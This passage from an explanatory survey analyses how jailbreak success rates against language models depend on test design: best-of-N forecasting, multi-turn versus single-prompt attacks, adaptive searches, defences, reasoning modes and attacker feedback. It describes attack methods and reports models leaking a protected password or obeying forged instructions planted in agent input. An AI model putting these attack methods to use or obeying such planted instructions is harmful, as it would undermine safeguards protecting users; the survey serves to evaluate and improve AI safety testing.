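For instance, if 40% of the goals have survived 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about $0.4 \times 0.1^{0.3}$, or 20%, should survive 1,000.

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals for every combination of three attacks, two targets and two judges. They drew 100 of these attempts per goal, used them to predict the best-of-1,000 rate, and compared the prediction with the true rate. SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that uses each goal's observed rate. Its largest average error for any of the 12 combinations was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

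Their fits also show how the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. ADV-LLM uses a model trained to write text that is added to the request, while text augmentation randomly changes the request's letters. The table shows the beta-binomial formula's rates for the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using the published $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and HarmBench's judge.

| Attack | α | β | One attempt | Best of 15 | Best of 1,000 | Measured best of 1,000 |
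|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 56% | 90% | 93% |

Whether ADV-LLM or text augmentation is the stronger attack depends on the number of attempts. ADV-LLM would look nearly twice as effective in a one-shot test, but by 15 attempts it has fallen behind in both the measured and the fitted success rates.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach 95% of the goals. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues report, with 200 attempts per goal, it predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223. These errors of up to about a fifth would be acceptable for most planning.

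The forecasts depend on the beta distribution describing the goals reasonably well. It passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many goals had success chances near zero or one. SABER also tended to underestimate the true rate, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Feng and colleagues didn't test the most expensive frontier models.

Goals that can never succeed pose a deeper problem. Under a plain beta distribution, every goal eventually succeeds, so the ASR approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest assuming that a share $\pi$ of the goals is unbreakable, so that the rate levels off at $1-\pi$. But a goal with a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so the data can hardly distinguish it from an unbreakable one. Forecasts for very large $N$ therefore depend mostly on which version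 the tester assumes. Using 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000 is much safer than using them to predict it at a million.

Kazdan and colleagues' model doesn't apply to successive tries by an adaptive attacker, because it assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. They explicitly exclude jailbreak methods that learn from earlier attempts. An attacker that learns from refusals may have a better chance on its tenth try than on its first, while one that has already used its best approaches may have a worse chance. Testers could treat each full campaign as one attempt, since each campaign starts without information from earlier ones. But running 100 campaigns on each of 159 goals, with ten calls to the target per campaign, would take 159,000 calls.

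### Success against turns and cost

A success curve is useful for adaptive attacks too, because it doesn't require the chance of success to stay the same. Let $T$ be the turn in which the first harmful reply appears. The *hazard* at turn $t$ is the chance that the target fails in that turn, given that it hasn't failed before:

$$h(t)=P(T=t \mid T\ge t).$$

The share of conversations that have succeeded by turn $t$ is then

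$$F(t)=1-\prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(s)\bigr).$$

If the hazard is always $p$, this reduces to the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^t$. Medical researchers use the same method, called *survival analysis*, to study the time until death or relapse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to conversations with up to eight follow-up messages meant to make a model abandon a correct answer. The event in that paper is a wrong answer, but red teamers can use a harmful reply instead.

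Two shop assistants could each reveal the discount code in 60% of ten-turn conversations, one nearly always within the first two turns and the other only from turn eight onward. The 60% figure doesn't distinguish the first assistant, which a casual customer can defeat, from the second, which only a persistent customer can. If the second assistant's cumulative failure rate is still rising at turn ten, a longer test would probably find more failures.

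A curve also makes better use of conversations that end early. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of up to ten turns, and 20 succeed within five. The attacker's model then refuses to continue in another 30. Of the remaining 50, ten succeed by turn ten. Counting the 30 interrupted conversations as failures gives a success rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 43%. The *Kaplan–Meier* method counts them for as long as they lasted. A fifth of the 100 conversations succeeded in the first five turns, and a fifth of the 50 that continued succeeded in the next five, so the estimated success rate is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 36\%$.

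This is only right if the interrupted conversations would have gone like the others, which is unlikely if the attacker's model refuses mainly on the most dangerous goals. Conversations that reach the turn limit are also incomplete, or *censored*, because nobody knows what would have happened in another turn. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats runs that reach its 20-step limit as censored.

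A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that a target is becoming more resistant. For the target with a 0.39 chance of a successful attack on half its goals and a 0.01 chance on the other half, the first attempt succeeds on 20% of goals. The sixth succeeds on only about 4% of the remaining goals, even though the target's behaviour hasn't changed, because earlier attempts have already achieved most of the easy ones.

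Most attackers stop working on a goal after the first success. If the judge correctly identified that success, stopping doesn't affect the share of goals reached within the budget, since further attempts can't undo a success. But it distorts the success rate per attempt. Suppose an attacker has up to ten attempts at each of 100 goals, always reaches 50 of them on the first attempt, and never reaches the other 50. The easy goals take 50 attempts and the hard ones 500. Dividing the 50 successes by 550 attempts gives 9%, although the one-shot ASR is 50%. To find the one-shot rate, the tester should count only the first attempt at each goal. Nguyen and colleagues note that the judge used to decide when an attack stops also affects which responses a second judge can assess.

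Stopping early also means that some goals use much more of the budget than others, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget. The horizontal axis can show turns, calls to the target or money, and the choice matters because these can differ widely. The program that extracted the shop's code in three turns, for example, had needed nine calls. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which is about problem solving rather than attacks, distinguishes success within $k$ attempts per problem from the number of problems solved within a given total budget. Suppose an attacker stops at the first success and can make up to 50 attempts per goal. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success on every goal, the attacker needs about five attempts per goal. If every attempt succeeds on a fifth of the goals and none succeeds on the rest, it needs about 40 per goal and achieves only a fifth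 as many goals.

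## What fixed and adaptive tests find on the same models

When researchers run both kinds of test on the same model, the adaptive test usually finds more failures. But the gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than 90, and sometimes the fixed test finds more. Most studies, like GAO's, change something besides the method, such as the goals or the number of tries.

### The largest comparison

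*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI security products. Every model received the same 2,006 single prompts. Each also faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, 6,986 in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models.

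| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed five times as often in the multi-turn test as on single prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often. Amazon's three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test than on single prompts.

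These gaps would measure the effect of the method only if both tests pursued the same goals, and the report does not state that they did. It sorts the single prompts by type of content, such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, but the multi-turn attacks by categories such as murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal". Across all 15 models, 61% of the 75 multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of the 54 about bomb threats. A different mix of topics could therefore change a model's rate by many points even if the method stayed the same.

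The Nova results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the multi-turn goals were easier for every model, because then all the rates would have risen. But the Nova models may have done better because they handle conversations well, or because they are weak on topics that are common among the single prompts.

Another weakness is that Conley and Chang took the verdicts on success from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they don't describe how people or software had reached them. The attacks also came in groups of almost five per conversation, so 466 attacks carry less information than 466 separate conversations would. Cisco says that the findings inform its product AI Defense and concludes that protection has to come from outside the model. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. The tests also left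 out the filters and hidden instructions that finished products add.

Song and colleagues matched the goals more closely by having ADV-LLM write single prompts for the same harmful goals as their scripted conversations. The conversations succeeded more often, and success increased with the number of turns. However, Song and colleagues had already selected the scripts for success on other models, an advantage the single prompts may not have had. Neither the scripts nor the single prompts adapt to the model's replies, so the comparison concerns only the number of turns.

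### The same goals for every method

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 7,826 harmful goals. The fixed attack put each goal into six standard disguises, such as an encoding. A second attack rewrote each request once, using a persuasion technique, without seeing any reply. A third used a tree search guided by the target's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

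| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Against Opus 4.8, the tree search was at least eight times as effective per goal as the disguises. The disguises succeeded 80 times, so they reached at most 80 of the 7,826 goals, or 1.0%. The two success rates differ by a factor of 50 because the rate for disguises counts six attempts per goal, while the rate for the tree search counts one. Each search also had more tries, since it could send up to about a dozen messages at each of three levels. Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher success rate may simply come from a larger search budget.

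Just over half of the search's successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. If that step consisted of the search's opening messages, the attacker wrote them before seeing any reply, so much of the gap would come from better-written messages rather than adaptation. The search also keeps rewriting a single prompt instead of continuing a conversation, so the study provides little evidence about multi-turn attacks.

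The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported higher rates for the tree search, 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. It used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the replies it reviewed. Franco later switched to the stricter panel of five. The panel reviews only replies that another model flagged during the attack, so it can remove false alarms but not recover successes that model missed. Franco read only small samples of the confirmed replies himself.

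In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared early and late stages of the same attacks. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what it reads. Software checked whether the output contained a specific forbidden result. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests, or 315 per target. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept its memory between them, while the target started each round in a new session.

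| Target | Success in round 1 | Success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract for the ICML conference gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, which Jain and colleagues have since revised.)

Both columns use the same goals, models and scoring, so these can't explain the rise, though some of it may come simply from having 14 more tries. The success rate was still climbing at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more. But the first column measures how well an improvised opening message works, not how well a fixed suite does. An attacker with 15 rounds may use the first to explore, and a list of attacks that had already worked elsewhere might have done better.

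Jain and colleagues also turned adaptive attacks into a fixed test by recording the attacker's messages from 62 successful contests and replaying each sequence three times against every model. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67%) on the model originally beaten, but in only 44 of 372 (12%) on the other two. Sequences that had worked against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A suite built from Gemini's failures would therefore make GPT-5.4 look very safe, even though a live attacker could still beat it.

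### When the fixed test finds more

Huang and colleagues compared published multi-turn tests with attackers they had trained against each of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of their tasks concern reliability. In the first, the model gives a correct answer and the user tries to make it say it was wrong. In the second, the user mentions a preference, such as a dietary restriction, and the test checks whether the model later ignores it. The table shows how often the published test and the better of two trained attackers each caused a failure.

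| Target | Gives up a correct answer: published test | Trained attacker | Ignores a preference: published test | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6% | 58.0% | 40% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 35% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5% | 16.2% |

The first task shows how a fixed test can go out of date. Its 73 cases, which date from February 2024, produced almost no failures in the Llama and Qwen models. The trained attackers still got those models to abandon correct answers in 21% to 52% of cases, so the weakness remained despite the near-zero scores.

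On the second task, the published test found more failures than the trained attackers in three of the five models. This is weak evidence because the test had only 20 conversations, so a 40% failure rate means eight failures and 5% means one. But it contradicts the paper's summary, which says that static tests found few or no failures. People wrote these conversations to be difficult in a particular way, and the trained attackers evidently didn't find anything as effective against the smaller models.

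The comparison also favours the attackers because, on the first task, they practised on the same 73 cases that the researchers used to score them. The published averages of 45%, 19% and 77% for the three tasks use the better attacker's result for each model, so someone who had to choose one of the two attackers in advance would do worse.

The third task was jailbreaking, with 574 harmful target texts from AdvBench. No published multi-turn suite was available for comparison, so the baseline was prompts from an untrained model, which succeeded 2% to 7% of the time. A trained attacker that sent one message succeeded 60% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. One that sent two messages did about equally well on Mistral but far worse on the other four models, at 18% to 33%. An extra turn can therefore lower the success rate, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because longer conversations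 make it harder for the attacker to learn which message led to success.

### Defences that looked nearly unbreakable

Some of the widest gaps appear in tests of *defences*, which are extra training, instructions or filters meant to stop attacks. In 2024, Li and colleagues had experienced red teamers attack four defences on a small Llama 3 model. Up to three people worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, each person for at most 30 minutes. The study compared their results with those of six automated single-prompt attacks.

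| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0%, reported by its makers | Not run |

The paper's best-known claim is that human testers had success rates above 70% against defences where automated attacks had single-digit rates. This is true of LAT and Cygnet, but human testers fell short of 70% against RR, and automated attacks did quite well against DERTA. Cygnet also looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but human testers beat it more often than they beat RR.

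These results compare skilled people who held conversations with the models and automated programs that lacked that skill and did not hold conversations. At least one of the programs, PAIR, did adapt by rewriting its prompt after each refusal, so adaptation alone can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues also advise caution because the set-ups differed. The results are dated too, because both the models and the automated attacks have changed greatly since then.

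In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the kind of attack most likely to beat it and tuned that attack with plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two prompt injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks hadn't just fooled the judge.

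Like GAO's test, these results show that attacks can succeed, but the researchers deliberately did not consider how many resources an attack requires. They also tested each defence in isolation, while a commercial product may combine several with account monitoring. Still, the results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

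### Which model looks safest

The choice of test can change which model a buyer would pick. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate of Cisco's 15 models on single prompts and the lowest in the multi-turn test. Gemini 3 Pro failed about half as often as Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but more than nine times as often in the multi-turn test. The conversational strategy made little difference on average. The five main families of strategy had success rates between 20% and 30% across all models, but within each family, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart.

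Adaptive tests can also disagree with each other. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded 25 times out of 315 against Opus 4.6 and 30 times against GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be chance. A broader check, which also counted forbidden text inside quotations and refusals, raised the totals to 48 for Opus and 34 for GPT-5.4, reversing their order. The choice of attacker made an even larger difference. Against the same three targets, Opus succeeded as the attacker in 53 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 in 17.

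The models also have opposite weaknesses that the overall rates don't show. Jain and colleagues ran 60 new contests per target on scenarios where the first results had differed most. In one, a coding assistant has to protect a previous user's password. Attackers got the password from Opus 30 times, from GPT-5.4 six times and from Gemini three times. In another, attackers use a forged instruction to try to get a research paper accepted, which worked on Gemini 26 times, on GPT-5.4 once and never on Opus. A company that needs a model to guard passwords would choose poorly if it relied on the overall rates.

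Franco's results show that a newer model isn't necessarily more robust. Across the tree search and the persuasive rewrites combined, attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. But he attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of its higher rate. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes an attack needs to count as a success. If one or two out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the least robust. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

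Franco attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to its refusals. Fable 5 returned a non-empty reply to only 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attacks that drew a reply, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Each model replied to a different set of prompts, so these rates don't cover the same goals and don't show that the models are about equally safe. They also leave out empty replies, which stop an attacker as well as a polite refusal does. The original rates, which count every attack, are a better measure of how exposed a model is. The number of empty replies would matter more to someone choosing a useful model, but Franco didn't test how often the models refuse harmless requests.

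The models' failure rates also varied by topic. Opus 4.8 failed on 9.2% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was particularly weak on psychological manipulation, where 46% of attacks succeeded.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much it estimated, in July 2026, that an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to break, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

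Fable 5 resisted every attack in this test, whereas Franco recorded 620 successes against it. Franco counted each individual success on goals from ten areas, including misinformation, where Fable 5 was weakest. FAR.AI was looking for a method that works reliably in a few very dangerous areas. A model can be very hard to break by FAR.AI's standard and still occasionally give a harmful reply about something else.

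### Whether reasoning makes a model safer

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let users switch this on or off. When Conley and Chang switched it on for Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-prompt rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. This comparison is valid even if Cisco's two tests don't share the same goals, because they ran the same tests in both modes.

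*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found a similar drop using an adaptive attack that runs up to six conversations at once. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young attributes the drop to reasoning alone, but the two models are separate releases, so their training may also differ. The same DeepSeek model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and a separate safety classifier agreed with its verdicts on 79% of a sample. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

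Other studies found the opposite. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested nine models, mostly small open ones, with four single-prompt attacks. Reasoning nearly always made the attacks more successful. On Qwen3 8B, for example, it raised the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient from 0.8% to 9.2% on AdvBench and from 13% to 26% on HarmBench. One exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where reasoning lowered the success rate of another attack on AdvBench from 76% to 55%.

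Some of these results are hard to rely on. For the AutoDAN attack, the published rates on AdvBench and HarmBench are almost identical for all four Qwen3 models, which looks like a copying mistake. Reasoning can't be switched off in the two DeepSeek models in the study, so Yang compared them with different models. The judges seem to have read the reasoning as well as the answer, which would give them more text where they could find something harmful.

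*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 fixed harmful requests with reasoning on and off, comparing each model only with itself. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model. A single safety classifier labeled the answers.

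Model size might explain part of the conflict but not all of it, and differences in the prompts or judges probably matter too. *SafeRBench* (2025) also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models. Reasoning made the smallest model riskier, the middle sizes safer and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. But the three models in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* are middle sizes from the same family, and reasoning made all of them riskier.

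Young suggests that the conflict comes from differences in the attacks, because studies that find more harm often target the reasoning itself. This doesn't fit Yang's results well, since his attacks are general. The explanation that reasoning helps in conversations and hurts on single prompts is also insufficient, because Grok improved on both.

With reasoning on, the clearest increases in harm come from Qwen3 and the clearest decreases from Grok and Kimi. The developers of Grok and Kimi may have trained them to use their reasoning differently when a request is harmful. Running the same fixed suite and the same adaptive attack on all three families would help to test this. Until then, a success rate measured with reasoning off is a poor guide to the same model's rate with reasoning on, and even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

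## Whether conversation, feedback or extra attempts explain the difference

The shop's tester had three advantages over the list of 40 messages: a conversation already under way, replies to learn from and more tries. Any of these can raise the score in an adaptive test. If extra tries explain the higher score, testers could get the same result by resending fixed prompts many times. If the conversation weakens refusals, recorded conversations would work about as well as live ones. A test needs a live attacker only if the higher score comes from learning from the replies.

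### What each explanation predicts

If conversation weakens refusals, a message should work more often at the end of a conversation than in a fresh chat, even if nobody reads the replies in between. If the attacker learns from the replies, hiding them from the attacker should lower the success rate, even with the same number of turns and calls to the target. If extra tries alone explain the gap between conversations and single prompts, it should disappear once both use the same number of calls. More than one explanation can be true, and how much each contributes may differ from model to model.

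Many published comparisons don't separate the effects of conversation, feedback and extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns but only 35% with one, and attributes the difference to adaptation. But if each prompt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed $1-0.65^5 = 88\%$ of the time without any adaptation. This figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others, so adaptation may well have helped, but these two rates are no evidence that it did.

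### How much extra tries explain

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues ran automated attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models. After allowing for what an attacker learns from refusals, they concluded that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks, which means repeating them and counting any success. This mainly challenges the idea that conversation itself makes attacks more effective, and learning from replies may still help attackers.

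Feng and colleagues report a similar comparison in their work on SEMA, the attacker that plans all its messages without seeing a reply. On 159 HarmBench goals, with one attempt per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded 79.8% of the time and Jailbreak-R1, a trained single-prompt attacker, 15.1%. With more attempts, the gap shrank from about 65 percentage points to about three. Jailbreak-R1 reached 93.5% with 50 attempts per goal, and SEMA reached 96.8% with five. Jailbreak-R1's 50 attempts take 50 calls, while five SEMA conversations take at most 35, since each has at most seven turns.

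A fair comparison at a small budget gives Jailbreak-R1 seven single prompts, because one SEMA conversation takes up to seven calls. If all goals were equally hard, Jailbreak-R1's 15.1% success rate would rise to 68% with seven attempts, still below SEMA's 79.8%. Differences in difficulty would lower the 68%, so it is a ceiling, though a rough one because the 15.1% comes from only 24 successes. This suggests that extra attempts explain most of the original gap on this model, leaving perhaps 12 points or more to the conversation or to SEMA's better-written messages.

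Sending the same conversation repeatedly also raises the chance that it succeeds at least once. When Song and colleagues sent the recorded messages from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks to Llama 3.1 8B, 49% of the conversations succeeded on one try and 78% within ten, according to Llama Guard. The messages were identical on every try, so the rise came entirely from random variation in the target's replies and the judge's verdicts.

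Testers can also take tries away from adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues did this with five methods on the same 159 HarmBench goals. In the generous setting, each method ran in its original configuration, with up to 50 calls to the target. In the limited setting, every method got at most ten calls and three retries per turn, and could not restart after a failure. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5, first according to each method's own judge and then counting only successes that all three judges in the study confirmed.

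| Method | Own judge, 50 calls | Own judge, 10 calls | All judges, 50 calls | All judges, 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack lost nearly half of its successes under either judging method, and ActorBreaker lost more than half, while Crescendo lost almost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' rules. ActorBreaker can switch to a different line of conversation, X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy, and Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly, so all three can use a large budget. On the other three targets, Crescendo had the highest success rate of the five methods under the limited budget and strict judging, although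 its rate was unremarkable in the generous setting.

This is good evidence that published success rates partly reflect how long the attacker was allowed to search, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of extra tries from that of learning. An attacker that restarts because its last conversation failed gets another try and also acts on what it read, and the limited setting removes both.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two sources of variety between attempts. They ran the attack repeatedly with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting messages and controlling the conversation, but produced the messages in two ways. One used X-Teaming's pool of strategies, with a new strategy for every run. The other used Crescendo's single strategy at a temperature of 1.2, so that each run would turn out differently. Crescendo's messages reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming's climbed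 more slowly, but they ended about level. Random variation within one strategy eventually worked about as well as a planned set of strategies, as we would expect if a good part of the benefit comes from trying again.

### What the conversation adds

The clearest evidence that conversation matters comes from attackers that don't use the target's replies. Feng and colleagues trained versions of SEMA with a limit of one, three, five, seven or ten turns and tested them on a small Qwen model. Success rose with the number of turns up to seven, then fell at ten, possibly because the small attacker model couldn't write ten good messages. The judge scored only the last reply, so longer conversations didn't give the attacker more chances to succeed, and it couldn't have learnt from earlier replies. Longer attacks also contained more text in total, which may account for part of the effect.

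Another approach is to remove the earlier turns from a multi-turn attack. *MEEA* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded about 95% of the time on both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4. When its designers sent only the final message, the rate fell to 51% on Llama and 53% on GPT-4. The drop is large, but more than half of the successes didn't need the earlier turns. Some of the other attempts may have failed only because the final message didn't make sense on its own.

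In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) deleted only one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and had the target answer the final message again. The attack then failed in 47% of cases. This figure probably overestimates the share of exchanges that were necessary, because a newly generated reply can be harmless even when nothing has been deleted. In failed conversations, 6% of deletions made the attack succeed, so an earlier exchange can occasionally hinder the attacker.

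Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted messages from the beginning of successful attacks and replayed the rest in a new conversation, with new replies from the target. They looked for the shortest ending that reached the original score. For two-turn attacks by X-Teaming and by a trained attacker called TROJail, the final message alone was enough more than half the time. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the shortest such ending contained 51% of the messages on average.

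These averages leave out any attack that couldn't be reproduced even with every message restored. Each shorter ending was also a new attempt, and one lucky reply counted as a success. Both make conversations look less necessary than they are. Wei and colleagues also stress that a message not needed for the replay may have been essential for finding the later ones.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed each conversation in the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset into a single prompt and tested the prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. The condensed prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. So an attack that people developed over many turns can keep most of its effect as a single message.

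The comparison favours the condensed prompts in two ways. One of the reported scores keeps the best result from three condensed versions of each conversation, which amounts to three tries against one. The judge also saw the target's whole answer to the condensed prompt, but only the last reply in the original conversation. Because all the conversations had already succeeded against some model, the result shows that the words can work in a single prompt once somebody has found them, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found them without the conversation.

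Some models seem much more vulnerable in conversation. He et al. compared three single-prompt methods with four training-free conversational methods. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, none of the single-prompt methods succeeded more than 5.5% of the time on any of three sets of goals. The conversational method ActorAttack succeeded 27% to 41% of the time, and X-Teaming, another conversational method, also did far better than the single-prompt methods. But on Qwen2.5 7B, the best single-prompt method beat all four conversational ones.

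Even the result for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain. He and colleagues got 41% with ActorAttack, but in the SEMA paper, Feng and colleagues got 14% with the same judge and the same kind of HarmBench goals, and 3% with a second judge. Feng and colleagues noticed that ActorAttack's conversations often ended on a harmless topic, which a lenient judge may count as a success.

There is also evidence that a long conversation doesn't reliably weaken a target's refusals. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Continuing the same conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 points on average over six targets. Going back to the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points, and going back to that turn with only the messages needed to reach it raised it by 17.4. Finding those messages took extra calls to the target, so the methods didn't use equal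 numbers of calls. Still, if a long history reliably weakened refusals, removing most of it should have made the attacks less successful.

### What reading the replies adds

The most direct test is to hide the replies from an attacker and keep everything else the same. *CoER* (2026) reports such a test for prompt injection, with an attacker that could plant up to three instructions in material read by an AI agent. With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases. Without any record of its earlier attempts or of what the agent had done, it succeeded in 29.57%. With the same budget, removing feedback therefore lowered the success rate by about a quarter.

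This may overstate the value of feedback, because the attacker had learnt to use it in training and was then tested without it. An attacker trained without feedback might have lost less. The target was also an agent carrying out tasks, and the attack was a planted instruction, so the share could be quite different in a chat.

For chats, the closest comparison is between SEMA and its successor SEMA-Auto, which reads each reply before writing the next message. Feng and colleagues trained both directly against the model each would attack. On HarmBench goals, SEMA-Auto's success rate was 12 to 19 percentage points higher than SEMA's against each of four well-defended models, including GPT-6-Astra (38.4% versus 26.4%). On AdvBench requests, their success rates against GPT-6-Astra were nearly equal, at 61.0% and 59.8%.

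Those AdvBench and HarmBench figures come from different judges. If we swap the judges, SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA against GPT-6-Astra on HarmBench shrinks to 18.9% versus 17.6%, and SEMA is slightly ahead on AdvBench. The two attackers also had different base models and training, so even the larger gaps aren't purely the effect of reading replies. A third trained attacker, TRACE, read every reply but succeeded only about 4% of the time against GPT-6-Astra on both sets of goals.

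SEMA-Auto benefits from seeing the replies partly because it can stop after a success, whereas SEMA can carry on and end on a harmless reply. On five other models, SEMA's average success rate on HarmBench was 67% when only the last reply counted and 84% when any reply did. SEMA-Auto's rose from 82% to 89%, so the gap between the two attackers fell from 15 percentage points to five. A tester who scores every reply would get much of this benefit from an attacker that can't see the replies, but the judge would have more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

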